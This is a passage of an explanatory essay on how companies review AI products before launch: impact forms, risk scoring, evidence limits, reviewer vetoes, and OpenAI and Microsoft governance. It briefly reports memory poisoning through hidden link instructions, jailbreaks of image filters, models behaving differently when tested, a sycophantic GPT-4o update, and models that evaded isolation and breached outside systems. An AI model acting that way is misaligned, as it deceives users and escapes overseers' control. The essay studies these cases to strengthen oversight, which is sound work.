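Companies have reasonable objections to going further. An unreleased product could leak, though a small panel can sign the same agreements as outside experts and can often discuss what a product does without knowing its name. Speed is a harder problem, because a company couldn't assemble a new panel for each of 2,500 reviews a year. It could instead keep a standing panel for one kind of product, such as anything that moves customers' money. Panel members will also disagree. Someone who finds online banking difficult may love automatic payments, while someone with an irregular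 income dreads them. Reviewers need to hear both views rather than an average of the two.

The most serious worry is that a company will involve people only for show. It might invite them after it has fixed the design, choose the agreeable ones, and then cite their presence as approval. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found that AI practitioners are beginning to involve users and other outsiders but often struggle to do so meaningfully. One safeguard is for the company to answer each of the panel's objections in writing before launch and show the panel the answers. For most products, expert advice and user testing are probably enough. The case for giving people a real say in decisions is strongest when the harm is severe and falls on those who never chose to use the product.

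### How legal privilege affects what reviewers write

In the United States, attorney–client privilege generally lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to obtain legal advice. This encourages clients to be frank, which gives lawyers a chance to learn of unlawful plans and advise against them.

Legal privilege can also affect what people write down during an internal risk review. Suppose an engineer thinks that the bill-paying assistant will overdraw thousands of accounts. If the engineer says so in an email, a customer who sues may later use it to prove that the company knew about the risk. A company lawyer might therefore ask the engineer to raise the matter with the legal department first, to telephone instead of writing, or to leave out the word "thousands". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a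 guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Some of this caution is sensible, because people write down wild guesses as if they were facts. But if the warning never reaches the people deciding on the launch, they may release a product they would otherwise have changed.

Sending a copy to a lawyer doesn't by itself make a document privileged. The privilege covers requests for legal advice, so an ordinary discussion of whether a product is ready may fall outside it. The privilege also doesn't protect the underlying facts, such as how often the assistant misreads a bill.

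Legal privilege can also fail when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. The District of Columbia is suing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under its consumer protection law, and sought four documents in which Meta's researchers discussed lawyers' advice from 2022 and 2023. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025, describes the documents. In two, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation for executives on the harmful content that teenagers saw.

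Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether the company had committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

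Other judges have not settled the matter. In January 2026 a federal judge in California decided that the exception didn't apply to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July the D.C. Court of Appeals left Judge Williams's order in place, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had asked for a reversal.

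The dispute is about research, and the order doesn't mention a launch review. But reviewers elsewhere could reasonably conclude that a candid sentence may end up in court, and that a lawyer may ask them to remove it. A company that wants candid reviews can keep a factual record of the risks, which the decision-makers always see, and put legal advice in a separate memo. Lawyers could correct an overstatement in the factual record, but they shouldn't be able to delete a finding without the reviewer's agreement.

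## How reviewers assess a product

Reviewers record what they learn about a product in a case file, and whoever decides on the release relies on that file. A complete file covers what the product is for, how people might misuse it, whom it affects, where its data go, how it performed in tests, what the product team will change and what risk will remain. Much of this information first comes from the product team, so reviewers spend a lot of their time working out which statements are supported by evidence.

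The file can begin with an impact assessment form. Microsoft (2022) released its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* in June 2022, and a team in New Zealand used it to write the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*. Microsoft has since rewritten the standard behind the form, so its staff may now answer different questions. The 2022 version is still useful for studying how a form's design affects what a product team writes down.

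### Filling in the case file

In its guide to the form, Microsoft (2022) works through the example of an invented system that predicts how long each surgery patient will stay in hospital. Staff use the predictions to allocate beds, and administrators use them to schedule nurses' shifts.

The team first describes each intended use by stating who will use the system, for what purpose and where. This is more informative than a list of features. For example, the feature "Predicts length of stay" could be harmless, but reviewers can see who could get hurt when they read "Hospital staff use the predictions to allocate beds to surgery patients in the recovery wing." The team then answers the same eight questions separately for each intended use, because a wrong prediction harms patients and nurses in different ways.

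The team finds the other uses by listing everything anyone might do with the system, however outlandish, and sorting the results. In the hospital example, hacking into the system to change nurses' shifts counts as misuse. If an insurer refuses to pay for days beyond the predicted stay, that is an "unsupported use", meaning the team didn't design or test the system for it.

The form requires the team to describe how misuse would affect each group of people, but only to list unsupported uses. This is a weakness because the team could deal with the insurer in one line, even though the insurer could harm far more patients than the hacker. A reviewer should want the same account of harm for both categories.

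The guide has ten prompts about the people affected, covering bystanders and relatives as well as users. Microsoft's *Harms modeling*, another guide, also has separate questions about people who aren't customers. The invented hospital team lists emergency patients separately from patients with scheduled surgery, since a single row for "patients" would hide the group most at risk. The system may not have an emergency patient's medical history, so its predictions for them are less accurate, and the staff who treat them are under more stress.

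The guide also describes how a system that predicts the length of hospital stays could harm patients from low-income backgrounds. These patients may have a history of short stays because they couldn't afford longer ones. A system that learned from their records could predict short stays for similar patients, even very sick ones, and they could lose a bed as a result. Checking the records for errors wouldn't reveal this problem, because the records would be correct.

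The form's section on data mostly covers what data the system needs for training and whether existing data sets are suitable. A reviewer also needs to know what the product collects once people use it, where it sends that information, who can see it and when the company deletes it. Microsoft deals with privacy under a separate standard, which the form only mentions. For a product that stores information about its users, most of the privacy risk arises after training, so these data flows belong in the case file too.

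The file contains no test results at first. Microsoft's 2022 standard required reviewers to approve the assessment before development started, when the team could only predict how the system might fail. The team then had to update the form at least once a year, whenever it added an intended use, and before each new release stage. If a team skips these updates, its reviewers assess an outdated plan for the product.

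Finally, the team gathers the harms into a table with columns for the harm, the relevant part of Microsoft's standard and initial ideas for mitigations. The table has no column for how severe or likely the harm is, who will deal with it or by when. The team is supposed to discuss any unmitigated harms with its reviewers, but the form has no field for the residual risk. Reviewers sign only to confirm that people with different expertise worked on the document together.

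Microsoft has closed part of this gap in its newer rules for deploying other companies' AI applications. Where appropriate, teams assess how likely each risk is and how much harm it could do, then record the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead.

### Ranking the risks

A case file may list dozens of harms, and the product team can't work on all of them at once. A common way to rank them is to score each harm from 1 to 5 for severity and from 1 to 5 for likelihood, then multiply the two. Here are three scores for the invented assistant that pays people's bills:

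| Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every customer gets a confusing notification | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A criminal empties thousands of accounts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Some customers get a payment reminder a day late | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The confusing notification gets the same score as the emptied accounts, and the late reminder scores higher than both, because the scores are only ranks. A harm with a severity of 5 is worse than one with a severity of 1, but it may be a million times worse rather than five times.

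Suppose the notification wastes ten cents' worth of time for each of 200,000 customers every year, a total of $20,000. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a criminal takes $1,000 from each of 20,000 accounts, a total of $20 million. The average annual loss from theft is then $200,000, ten times the loss from the notification, although the two harms have the same score. Even this comparison understates how much worse the theft is, because some victims would miss their rent and could lose their homes, which the notification would not cause.

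The scores also encourage teams to work on the wrong risk. Cutting the chance of the theft from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would leave its score at 5, because the likelihood is already at the bottom of the scale. Making the notification slightly less common would lower its score to 4, so a team under pressure to lower its total would fix the notification.

It's better to set a severity threshold, so that any harm above it gets separate attention however unlikely it is. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses criteria work this way, since they depend on what a product could do to someone rather than on how often it would. Microsoft's "Bug Bar" defines severity levels for common AI security flaws and harmful content, so that two reviewers are less likely to rate the same problem differently. People still disagree about what counts as a problem. Microsoft classified 28 per cent of the AI cases reported to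 it in 2025 as "not a vulnerability".

A threshold can be too low. In the hospital example, the team classifies every use it thought of as sensitive, including tampering with the nurses' shifts. Almost any product could injure someone by some route, so reviewers should have to describe a plausible chain of events before they treat a harm as severe.

Reviewers should also state how uncertain they are. A likelihood score of "2" could be based on 10,000 tests or on a guess. It would be more useful to write that the assistant misread 20 of 10,000 test bills, so the true rate is probably between 1 in 320 and 1 in 820, and that nobody has tested handwritten bills. If the range is wide and the harm is severe, the company should plan for the highest error rate in the range or run more tests. Multiplied scores are fine for ranking minor problems, where a mistake does little harm.

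### Two reviews at Microsoft

The following two cases come from Microsoft's own 2026 materials, and the company presumably chose ones that reflect well on it.

The first concerns memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Bothra (2025) explains in *Unlock the power of personalization* that the assistant can remember facts such as a user's working style or a preference for bullet points. People also tell assistants more sensitive things, such as their illnesses or plans to resign, and wouldn't want these to appear in a draft while a colleague was watching.

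Attackers could also exploit an assistant's memory. Microsoft's researchers describe "AI recommendation poisoning", in which someone hides an instruction for the assistant in a link, often behind a "summarize with AI" button. If the instruction is to favour a certain product in future, one click could distort the assistant's advice for months without the user knowing.

Copilot's memory feature went through a Sensitive Uses review. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* says the team used the review to develop and deploy memory "safely with high standards of privacy and security". This gives the review's aim but not its findings, and the best clues to those are the product's controls. According to Bothra, users see a "Memory updated" signal, can turn memory off, and can hold temporary chats. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Introduces Copilot Memory* (2025) explains that administrators can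 also switch it off for everyone or for chosen groups.

These controls match the risks fairly well. The signal can help users notice when the assistant stores something it shouldn't, and temporary chats are useful for sensitive topics. But the controls aren't evidence that the review changed anything, because the product team may have planned all of them from the start. Some risk also remains, since the signal doesn't help users who ignore it. Microsoft has published a security case study on protecting AI memory that draws on problems reported by Johann Rehberger and two other researchers. The team should add reports like theirs to the case file at the next update.

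Microsoft gives much more detail about MAI-Image-1, a model that makes images from written descriptions, which it launched in autumn 2025. During training, the developers filtered out harmful material, such as images of child sexual abuse. They then tested the model in five steps:

1. They ran it with no safety filters. It produced some harmful images, especially in response to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
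2. They turned on filters that screen both the prompts and the finished images.
3. They tried hostile prompts from an internal collection, and added more detectors to catch borderline images that had got through.
4. They tested the improved filters on a public benchmark, where the remaining problem images were highly ambiguous.
5. They looked specifically at child safety.

The first step shows how much the product's safety depends on its filters. Nobody planned to release the model without them, but a filter could fail or someone could find a way around it.

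In the last step, the team found that the model could draw children even when the prompt didn't explicitly ask for them, for example from "people jumping on a trampoline". A filter that only checked for words like "child" would miss this. The team made the filter setting stricter, which blocked more images, including some harmless ones. Microsoft called the risk minor but considered the stricter setting appropriate because child safety is so serious.

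That is much the same reasoning as a severity threshold, and it seems right here, because someone who can't make a picture for a birthday card has lost very little. However, a decision-maker would need to know how many harmless images were blocked and how many troubling ones were prevented, and Microsoft gives neither number. If the new setting stopped ten more troubling images in every million and blocked 500 more harmless ones, the choice would be easy. If it blocked 200,000 harmless ones, the team should probably build a more accurate filter.

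For MAI-Image-2, which followed in spring 2026, the team kept the same basic filters and checked more than 2,000 images by hand. It found very few potentially harmful images, and those were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The filters blocked all the sexualised or exploitative content involving children, and the team rated the risk as low. After another round of tests, it still added stricter filtering of images of children before offering the model to developers on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI products.

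### How much the evidence can show

Suppose reviewers check 2,000 images from a different model and find nothing harmful. They can truthfully write "no harm found", but "harm unlikely" is a much stronger claim. If 1 image in 670 were harmful, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 2,000. So the test is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 670, but not that it is much lower. If customers made a million images a day, a rate just below 1 in 670 would mean almost 1,500 harmful ones. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the reviewers would need to check about three million images and find none harmful.

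This calculation assumes that the test images resemble the ones customers will ask for, but attackers ask for different ones. The result also depends on the testers' skill. Park and colleagues had 71 people try to make AI shopping assistants misbehave, with and without help from AI agents. On average, 4.0 per cent of their attacks succeeded without help and 14.2 per cent with it. A reviewer who saw only the first figure would have thought the assistants much safer than they were. The researchers also interviewed four responsible AI practitioners, who wanted to know what the testers had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix.

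Microsoft also treats red teaming and measurement as separate activities. A red team can show that a failure is possible, but testers need a representative sample of ordinary use to estimate how often it will happen.

Even a huge test can measure the wrong thing. Microsoft's 2022 guide gives the example of a system that looks for smiles and is said to detect emotion, although people can smile when they are miserable. A subtler version of the problem came up in the review of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. A user might ask about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, and the combination can point to a blood clot. An answer about muscle strain could get full marks for factual accuracy and still miss the possible clot. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions.

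Microsoft's researchers have found serious problems of this kind in commonly used red-teaming measures and in tests where one AI model grades another. They also found that some reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test, and are more likely to comply with harmful requests that seem hypothetical. Tests could therefore overstate the danger if they use many hypothetical requests, or understate it if a model behaves better when it detects a test. Reviewers can reduce these problems by making test prompts look like real use and having people check a sample of the AI's grades.

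Some evidence is too vague or too weak to use. Microsoft writes that tests of Copilot Cowork, its office agent, showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other failures, but doesn't say what it was compared with. The 2022 guide accepts marketing reports, along with surveys and experiments, as evidence that a system suits its purpose. A marketing report may show that people want a product without showing that it works.

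Good evidence can also arrive too late. The MAI-Image developers could remove abusive images from the training data before they trained the model. If they had found such images afterward, they would probably have had to retrain the model to remove the images' influence, which is expensive. So late findings tend to lead to filters, warnings and off switches, even when a design change would work better. A finding that arrives two days before launch may lead only to a promise to address the problem later.

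A gradual release leaves more time to fix problems. Copilot Cowork went to a limited group of customers in late March 2026 and became generally available in June, so the team had at least two months to fix what the first users found. But those first users bear the risk, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is an embarrassing email and much less reasonable when the harm is permanent.

### What a usable finding contains

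"We have concerns about payment accuracy" is not a usable finding, because the product team can agree with it and do nothing. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a later form than the one from 2022, comes with a warning that an assessment can't certify that a system is completely safe or fair. Its purpose is partly to produce "backlog items", which are tasks on the developers' to-do list. For the bill-paying assistant, a reviewer might write:

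- Harm: customers who approve a misread bill will pay the wrong amount, and those with little in the bank may then miss their rent.
- Evidence: the assistant misread 20 of 10,000 test bills. By the end of a two-week study, 14 of 20 people were approving payments without reading the amount. Nobody has tested handwritten bills.
- Required change: customers must type in the amount themselves if a bill is the first from a company, or differs by more than 20 per cent from the last one.
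- Owner: Karen Holt, who manages the payments engineers.
- Deadline: before anyone outside the company can use the assistant.

The owner should be someone who can assign engineers to the work, which usually rules out the reviewer. A deadline tied to a release stage still applies if the launch date moves. After the team makes the change, the reviewer can repeat the two-week study with some deliberately wrong amounts and count how many the customers catch.

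## Who can stop a launch, and what happened when reviewers objected

Suppose Karen Holt reads the finding about misread bills and declines to act on it. The launch is nine days away, and typing in amounts will annoy customers. The reviewer still thinks some people will miss their rent. The review framework determines what the reviewer can do next.

### Four powers

A framework can give reviewers any of four powers:

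- To advise is to put an opinion on the record. At most, Holt has to read it before she launches.
- To set a launch condition is to make a particular change compulsory. Holt can't launch until customers have to type in the amount, but she can launch as soon as they do.
- To veto is to block the release for as long as the reviewer objects.
- To escalate is to take the dispute to someone senior to both sides, who then decides.

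Launch conditions and vetoes can overlap. A demand that the assistant never misread a handwritten bill is effectively a veto, because no engineer could meet it. A reviewer who promises to lift a veto after a successful two-week study has effectively set a launch condition.

A reviewer's power also depends on what happens if nobody makes a decision. If the launch goes ahead unless someone stops it, Holt can get her way by not answering emails for nine days. She has more reason to compromise if the launch has to wait until the dispute is resolved, because then she needs an answer. A framework that lets reviewers escalate should specify who hears the dispute, how quickly they must decide, and whether the launch waits. It should also let the reviewer put the case in writing, since a director who hears about the problem only from Holt will probably hear mostly about the deadline.

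Escalating an objection doesn't help much if the senior person wants the launch even more than the product team does. A director who has promised the assistant to the chief executive by November isn't a neutral judge. Reviewers should be able to escalate serious harms to someone who made no such promise, such as a board committee.

In 2016, all five members of Facebook's research review group had to agree before a sensitive study could begin, so each had something close to a veto. But the group reviewed research rather than product launches.

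### Accepting a risk

Suppose Holt gives in and makes the change. The assistant will still make small mistakes that customers don't catch, and someone has to decide whether to release it anyway. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to release despite a known residual risk. A useful record might read:

"Priya Nair, head of consumer payments, accepts that about 600 customers a month will approve an amount that is wrong by less than 20 per cent. The company will refund any resulting charges. This acceptance ends on 1 March, or earlier if more than 60 customers a month report missing another payment."

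The name matters because a committee can accept a risk without any of its members feeling responsible for it. Without an end date, the company may never look at the decision again, and a risk that Nair accepted for three months could still be there in five years, when Nair has left and nobody remembers the reason.

The rank of the person who accepts a risk should depend on how bad the harm could be. Holt could reasonably accept the risk of a confusing notification herself, but she shouldn't be able to accept the risk that criminals will empty thousands of accounts, because she doesn't have the authority to compensate the victims or withdraw the product.

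"Acceptance" is a slightly misleading word, though. Nair won't lose her home if the assistant pays the wrong amount, and the people who might lose theirs didn't accept the risk. The record shows who is responsible for the decision, but not that the people at risk agreed to it, so risk acceptance is a poor substitute for asking them when the harm is severe.

### The argument for a veto

One argument for giving reviewers a veto is that product teams are rewarded for shipping, while much of the harm from a bad product falls on other people. Because advice can be ignored, the argument goes, someone who isn't rewarded for shipping should be able to stop a dangerous release.

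The premise about rewards seems broadly right. The product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions were tied to shipping, an ordinary incentive that affects honest people too. It is easier to believe that a risk is tolerable when you have spent a year on the product. A company could weaken this incentive without giving anyone a veto, for example by docking a team's bonuses for harms that appear within a year of launch.

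The premise about who gets hurt is true of some harms and not others. If the assistant sends a rude email to every customer, the company suffers most of the damage, but if it pays the wrong bills, customers suffer most of it. Suppose that launching in November instead of January would earn the company an extra $1.5 million and cost customers $4 million, of which the company would refund $500,000. The company would come out $1 million ahead, although the early launch would do $2.5 million more harm than good. This can happen without anyone at the company being careless or dishonest, if they leave other people's losses out of the calculation.

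The argument depends most on the premise that managers can ignore advice. A veto would add little if managers nearly always followed good advice. If they often ignore it, reviewers need something stronger, but requiring managers to reply to each objection in writing, or giving reviewers a right to escalate, would also make advice harder to ignore. The three premises therefore support giving reviewers more than an advisory role, but they don't establish that reviewers should have a veto.

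One objection is that reviewers don't bear the harm caused by delay. They may be blamed for approving a disastrous product, but if they hold back a good one, they will probably never hear from the people it would have helped. Suppose the reviewer is wrong about the misread bills, and the assistant would save 100,000 customers one $30 late fee a year. Each month of delay then costs those customers $250,000. The objection is serious, and saying that safety comes first doesn't answer it, because late fees are a harm too. A company can partly answer it by requiring the reviewer to estimate the harm from delay in the case file, state what evidence would persuade them to lift the veto, and renew the veto every two weeks or let it lapse.

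Another objection is that vetoes encourage teams to avoid review. If Holt knows that a reviewer can stop the assistant, she has more reason to describe it as "an inbox organiser", split it into small releases, or keep quiet about it until the week before launch. Teams already do some of this when reviewers can only set conditions, and companies can respond in the same way in both cases, by asking factual triage questions and having auditors open the product instead of rereading the form. A company that grants a veto should still expect to spend more on catching teams that avoid review.

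Executives can overrule a veto, since they hire the reviewers and can replace them, and they might replace a reviewer who stops three launches in a row. But overruling a reviewer takes more effort than ignoring one. If the framework requires the executive to sign a risk acceptance first, the executive at least has to read the objection and attach their name to the outcome. That makes a veto much stronger than advice, though not absolute.

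For most products, I expect launch conditions and a reliable right to escalate to do nearly everything a veto could, with less delay and less reason for teams to avoid review. A veto makes more sense for harms that are severe, hard to reverse and likely to fall on people who never chose the product. In those cases a mistaken delay usually does much less damage than a mistaken launch, and the company can't make up for the harm with a refund.

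### An objection that lost: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company had reviewed the update using several kinds of evidence. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users, as well as the model's answers about subjects such as suicide. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the new version in what the company called "vibe checks". An A/B test gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on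 the old version.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

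OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague warning from testers, and it chose to launch. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It wrote that the launch "was the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

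The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The favourable A/B result was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company's A/B tests also measure ratings of this kind, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on them.

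Still, OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so their warning may look more reliable in hindsight than it was. If they felt uneasy about every update, the company couldn't have used their unease to identify the bad ones.

A warning can justify a short delay even if such warnings are usually wrong. If a bad launch would do 20 times as much harm as a two-week delay, and two weeks would be long enough to find the fault, the delay is worthwhile when the warning has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being right. The testers could have asked for a launch condition, such as two weeks of conversations with people who were upset or making a big decision. This would have been easier to defend than a veto based on a feeling, and it might well have exposed the problem.

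Afterwards OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one. It also committed to blocking launches because of qualitative warnings "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It added sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional trial phase in which users could comment before some launches.

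These are sensible changes, and the commitment about qualitative warnings addresses exactly what went wrong. But in its account, the company doesn't name anyone who can invoke that commitment. If the same executives decide whether a tester's unease is serious enough to block a launch, testers can still only advise, though their advice should now count for more.

### Who decides about severe risks at OpenAI

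OpenAI revised its rules for much larger dangers nine days before it began rolling out the GPT-4o release. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. An overly agreeable chatbot falls well outside its scope, so a company can have detailed rules for stopping a catastrophe and much looser ones for an ordinary bad product.

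Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several functions reads reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.

The group can't delay a launch by refusing to finish its work. The framework says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" and that the company's leadership can make decisions without it. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The group's role is advisory, though it may be very influential. A chief executive could release a model against its recommendation without breaking the framework's decision-making rules.

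The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course of action, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can therefore stop a launch, but only if the directors learn about the problem in time. The framework requires the company to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendations, subject to limits on sensitive information. Both provisions make it more likely that the board will hear about a disagreement.

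Some evidence suggests that the committee intervenes. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" and that the committee had often asked for more information before a final review.

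Testimony in court is better evidence than a company's description of its own process, and the two requests show that the committee does sometimes intervene. But we can't tell from the quoted testimony which models were involved or what worried the committee. A delay would matter much more if it led to a stronger safeguard than if it only gave the directors an extra week to read the same report.

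### When the rule itself says stop

A company can also commit in advance to stopping when a model crosses a threshold, so that reviewers don't have to persuade it each time. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company must halt further development if a model reaches "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, and can't resume until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model would reach that level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

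In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. These details come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

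Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also began rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. This was consistent with the 2025 version, which said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. OpenAI also had a good reason for the rewrite, since it hadn't worked out in the old version what safeguards such a model would need.

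Still, a rule only weakly constrains people who can change it when it gets in their way. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes recommendations, but the leadership decides, as it does for launches. To make its thresholds harder to change, a company could require the board to approve any revision that would let a current project continue. It could also keep the old rule for models already in training and apply the new one only to later models.

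### OpenAI's reviews in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI described a process that starts well before public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

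A review between research and staff use is worthwhile even though customers don't have the product yet, because the model gains access to more systems at this point. In the research stage it runs in a closed environment, but when employees use it for real work it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. A model that behaves badly at this stage could damage the systems the company uses to build and monitor later models.

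Before that move, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easy its behaviour is to monitor. It replays records of past programming work to see how the model would have acted. It also installs the filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public version. Before public release it runs more safety tests, and for its most capable models it brings in outside testers. Reviewers can then also examine the alerts the model set off while employees used it, which wouldn't exist if the only review came just before launch.

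The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The word "may" leaves some doubt about how many decisions the group sees. The group has a firmer role in disclosure, where it settles disagreements about whether the company should publish an incident. Any employee can propose publication without a manager's permission, which makes this a small but useful form of escalation.

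OpenAI has also built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include an off switch. An incident in September suggests that giving the order may take longer than carrying it out. On the 20th, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. For the system to be useful, the company has to be clear about who can order a halt without asking anyone first.

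OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs on the most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries would be difficult because new abilities can appear unexpectedly.

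If a company took safety cases seriously, it would matter less whether reviewers had a veto. In the GPT-4o case, the testers had to give a reason not to launch, and they had only a feeling. With a safety case, the product team would have had to argue that the update wouldn't encourage people's worst impulses. The team had no test of sycophancy to cite, so a reviewer could have sent the safety case back without proving that anything was wrong.

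### What other AI developers promise

OpenAI's arrangements are more detailed than most. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how each company identifies, measures and reduces catastrophic risks, and who makes the decisions, which the paper calls risk governance. The median score for risk governance was 20 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's 49 per cent.

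None of the twelve companies had an established central risk function, meaning a group that coordinates all of a company's work on AI risk. NVIDIA came closest, with a score of 50 per cent, because it describes risk teams with the authority to intervene. Every other company scored 25 per cent or less.

Stelling and colleagues also looked for challenge functions, people or groups whose job is to push back on management's decisions. Seven companies scored 10 per cent or less. OpenAI shared the top score of 50 per cent with NVIDIA and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's score was for its Safety Advisory Group, but the researchers noted that the leadership can decide without the group. OpenAI scored higher, at 90 per cent, on the separate question of whether a company has an advisory committee.

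Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive for AI risk in any detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and release decisions, and makes the final decision with the chief executive. If both have to agree, the officer has a veto. But Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer is there to make decisions or to challenge them. Doing both is hard, because someone who helped approve a launch isn't well placed to question it later.

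The companies did better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent on this, making it the strongest part of their decision-making. Most have therefore written down some procedure for the decision, but few have given anyone the independent job of arguing against going ahead. Several frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it often isn't clear who has the final say.

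Some frameworks let a company lower its safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI's allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. This makes some sense, since refusing to help a criminal achieves less if the criminal can get the same help elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure themselves against each other, each company that lowers its standard gives the next a reason to do the same. A reviewer's objection could then fail because of another company's decision.

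These scores measure what the companies have published, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Google DeepMind, for example, scored 12 per cent on governance, partly because a revision of its framework replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Yet Google's 2026 progress report names a Launch Review forum that approves model releases. The low score reflects that outsiders couldn't tell from the framework who made the decision, though someone may have been making it.

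### Powers held by outsiders

A regulator or court can give someone outside the company the power to stop a launch. The FTC, for example, proposed freezing Facebook's releases until an independent assessor approved the company's privacy programme. Executives couldn't have overruled the assessor or declined to renew the assessor's term on a committee, as they may be able to with an internal reviewer. But such a ban would hold back harmless products along with dangerous ones.

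Meta's more recent settlement with US states seems mainly about changing existing products. In August 2026 the company settled with attorneys general from across the country over alleged deception and harm to minors, and made a separate agreement with Texas. *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says the agreements require numerous changes to Facebook and Instagram and could cost Meta about $18 billion.

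It is unclear from that summary whether Meta must also review new products before releasing them. Such a duty would apply to features that nobody has built yet, whereas an order to change a feature deals with a harm already found. The FTC's 2020 order does require reviews of new features, but only for privacy.

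## Running a pilot of a review framework

Before requiring every product team to follow a review framework, a company can run a pilot, which is a limited trial with stated questions and measures. The pilot can show whether the company's rules for who reviews what, and who can stop a launch, catch any risks.

A pilot should answer four questions:

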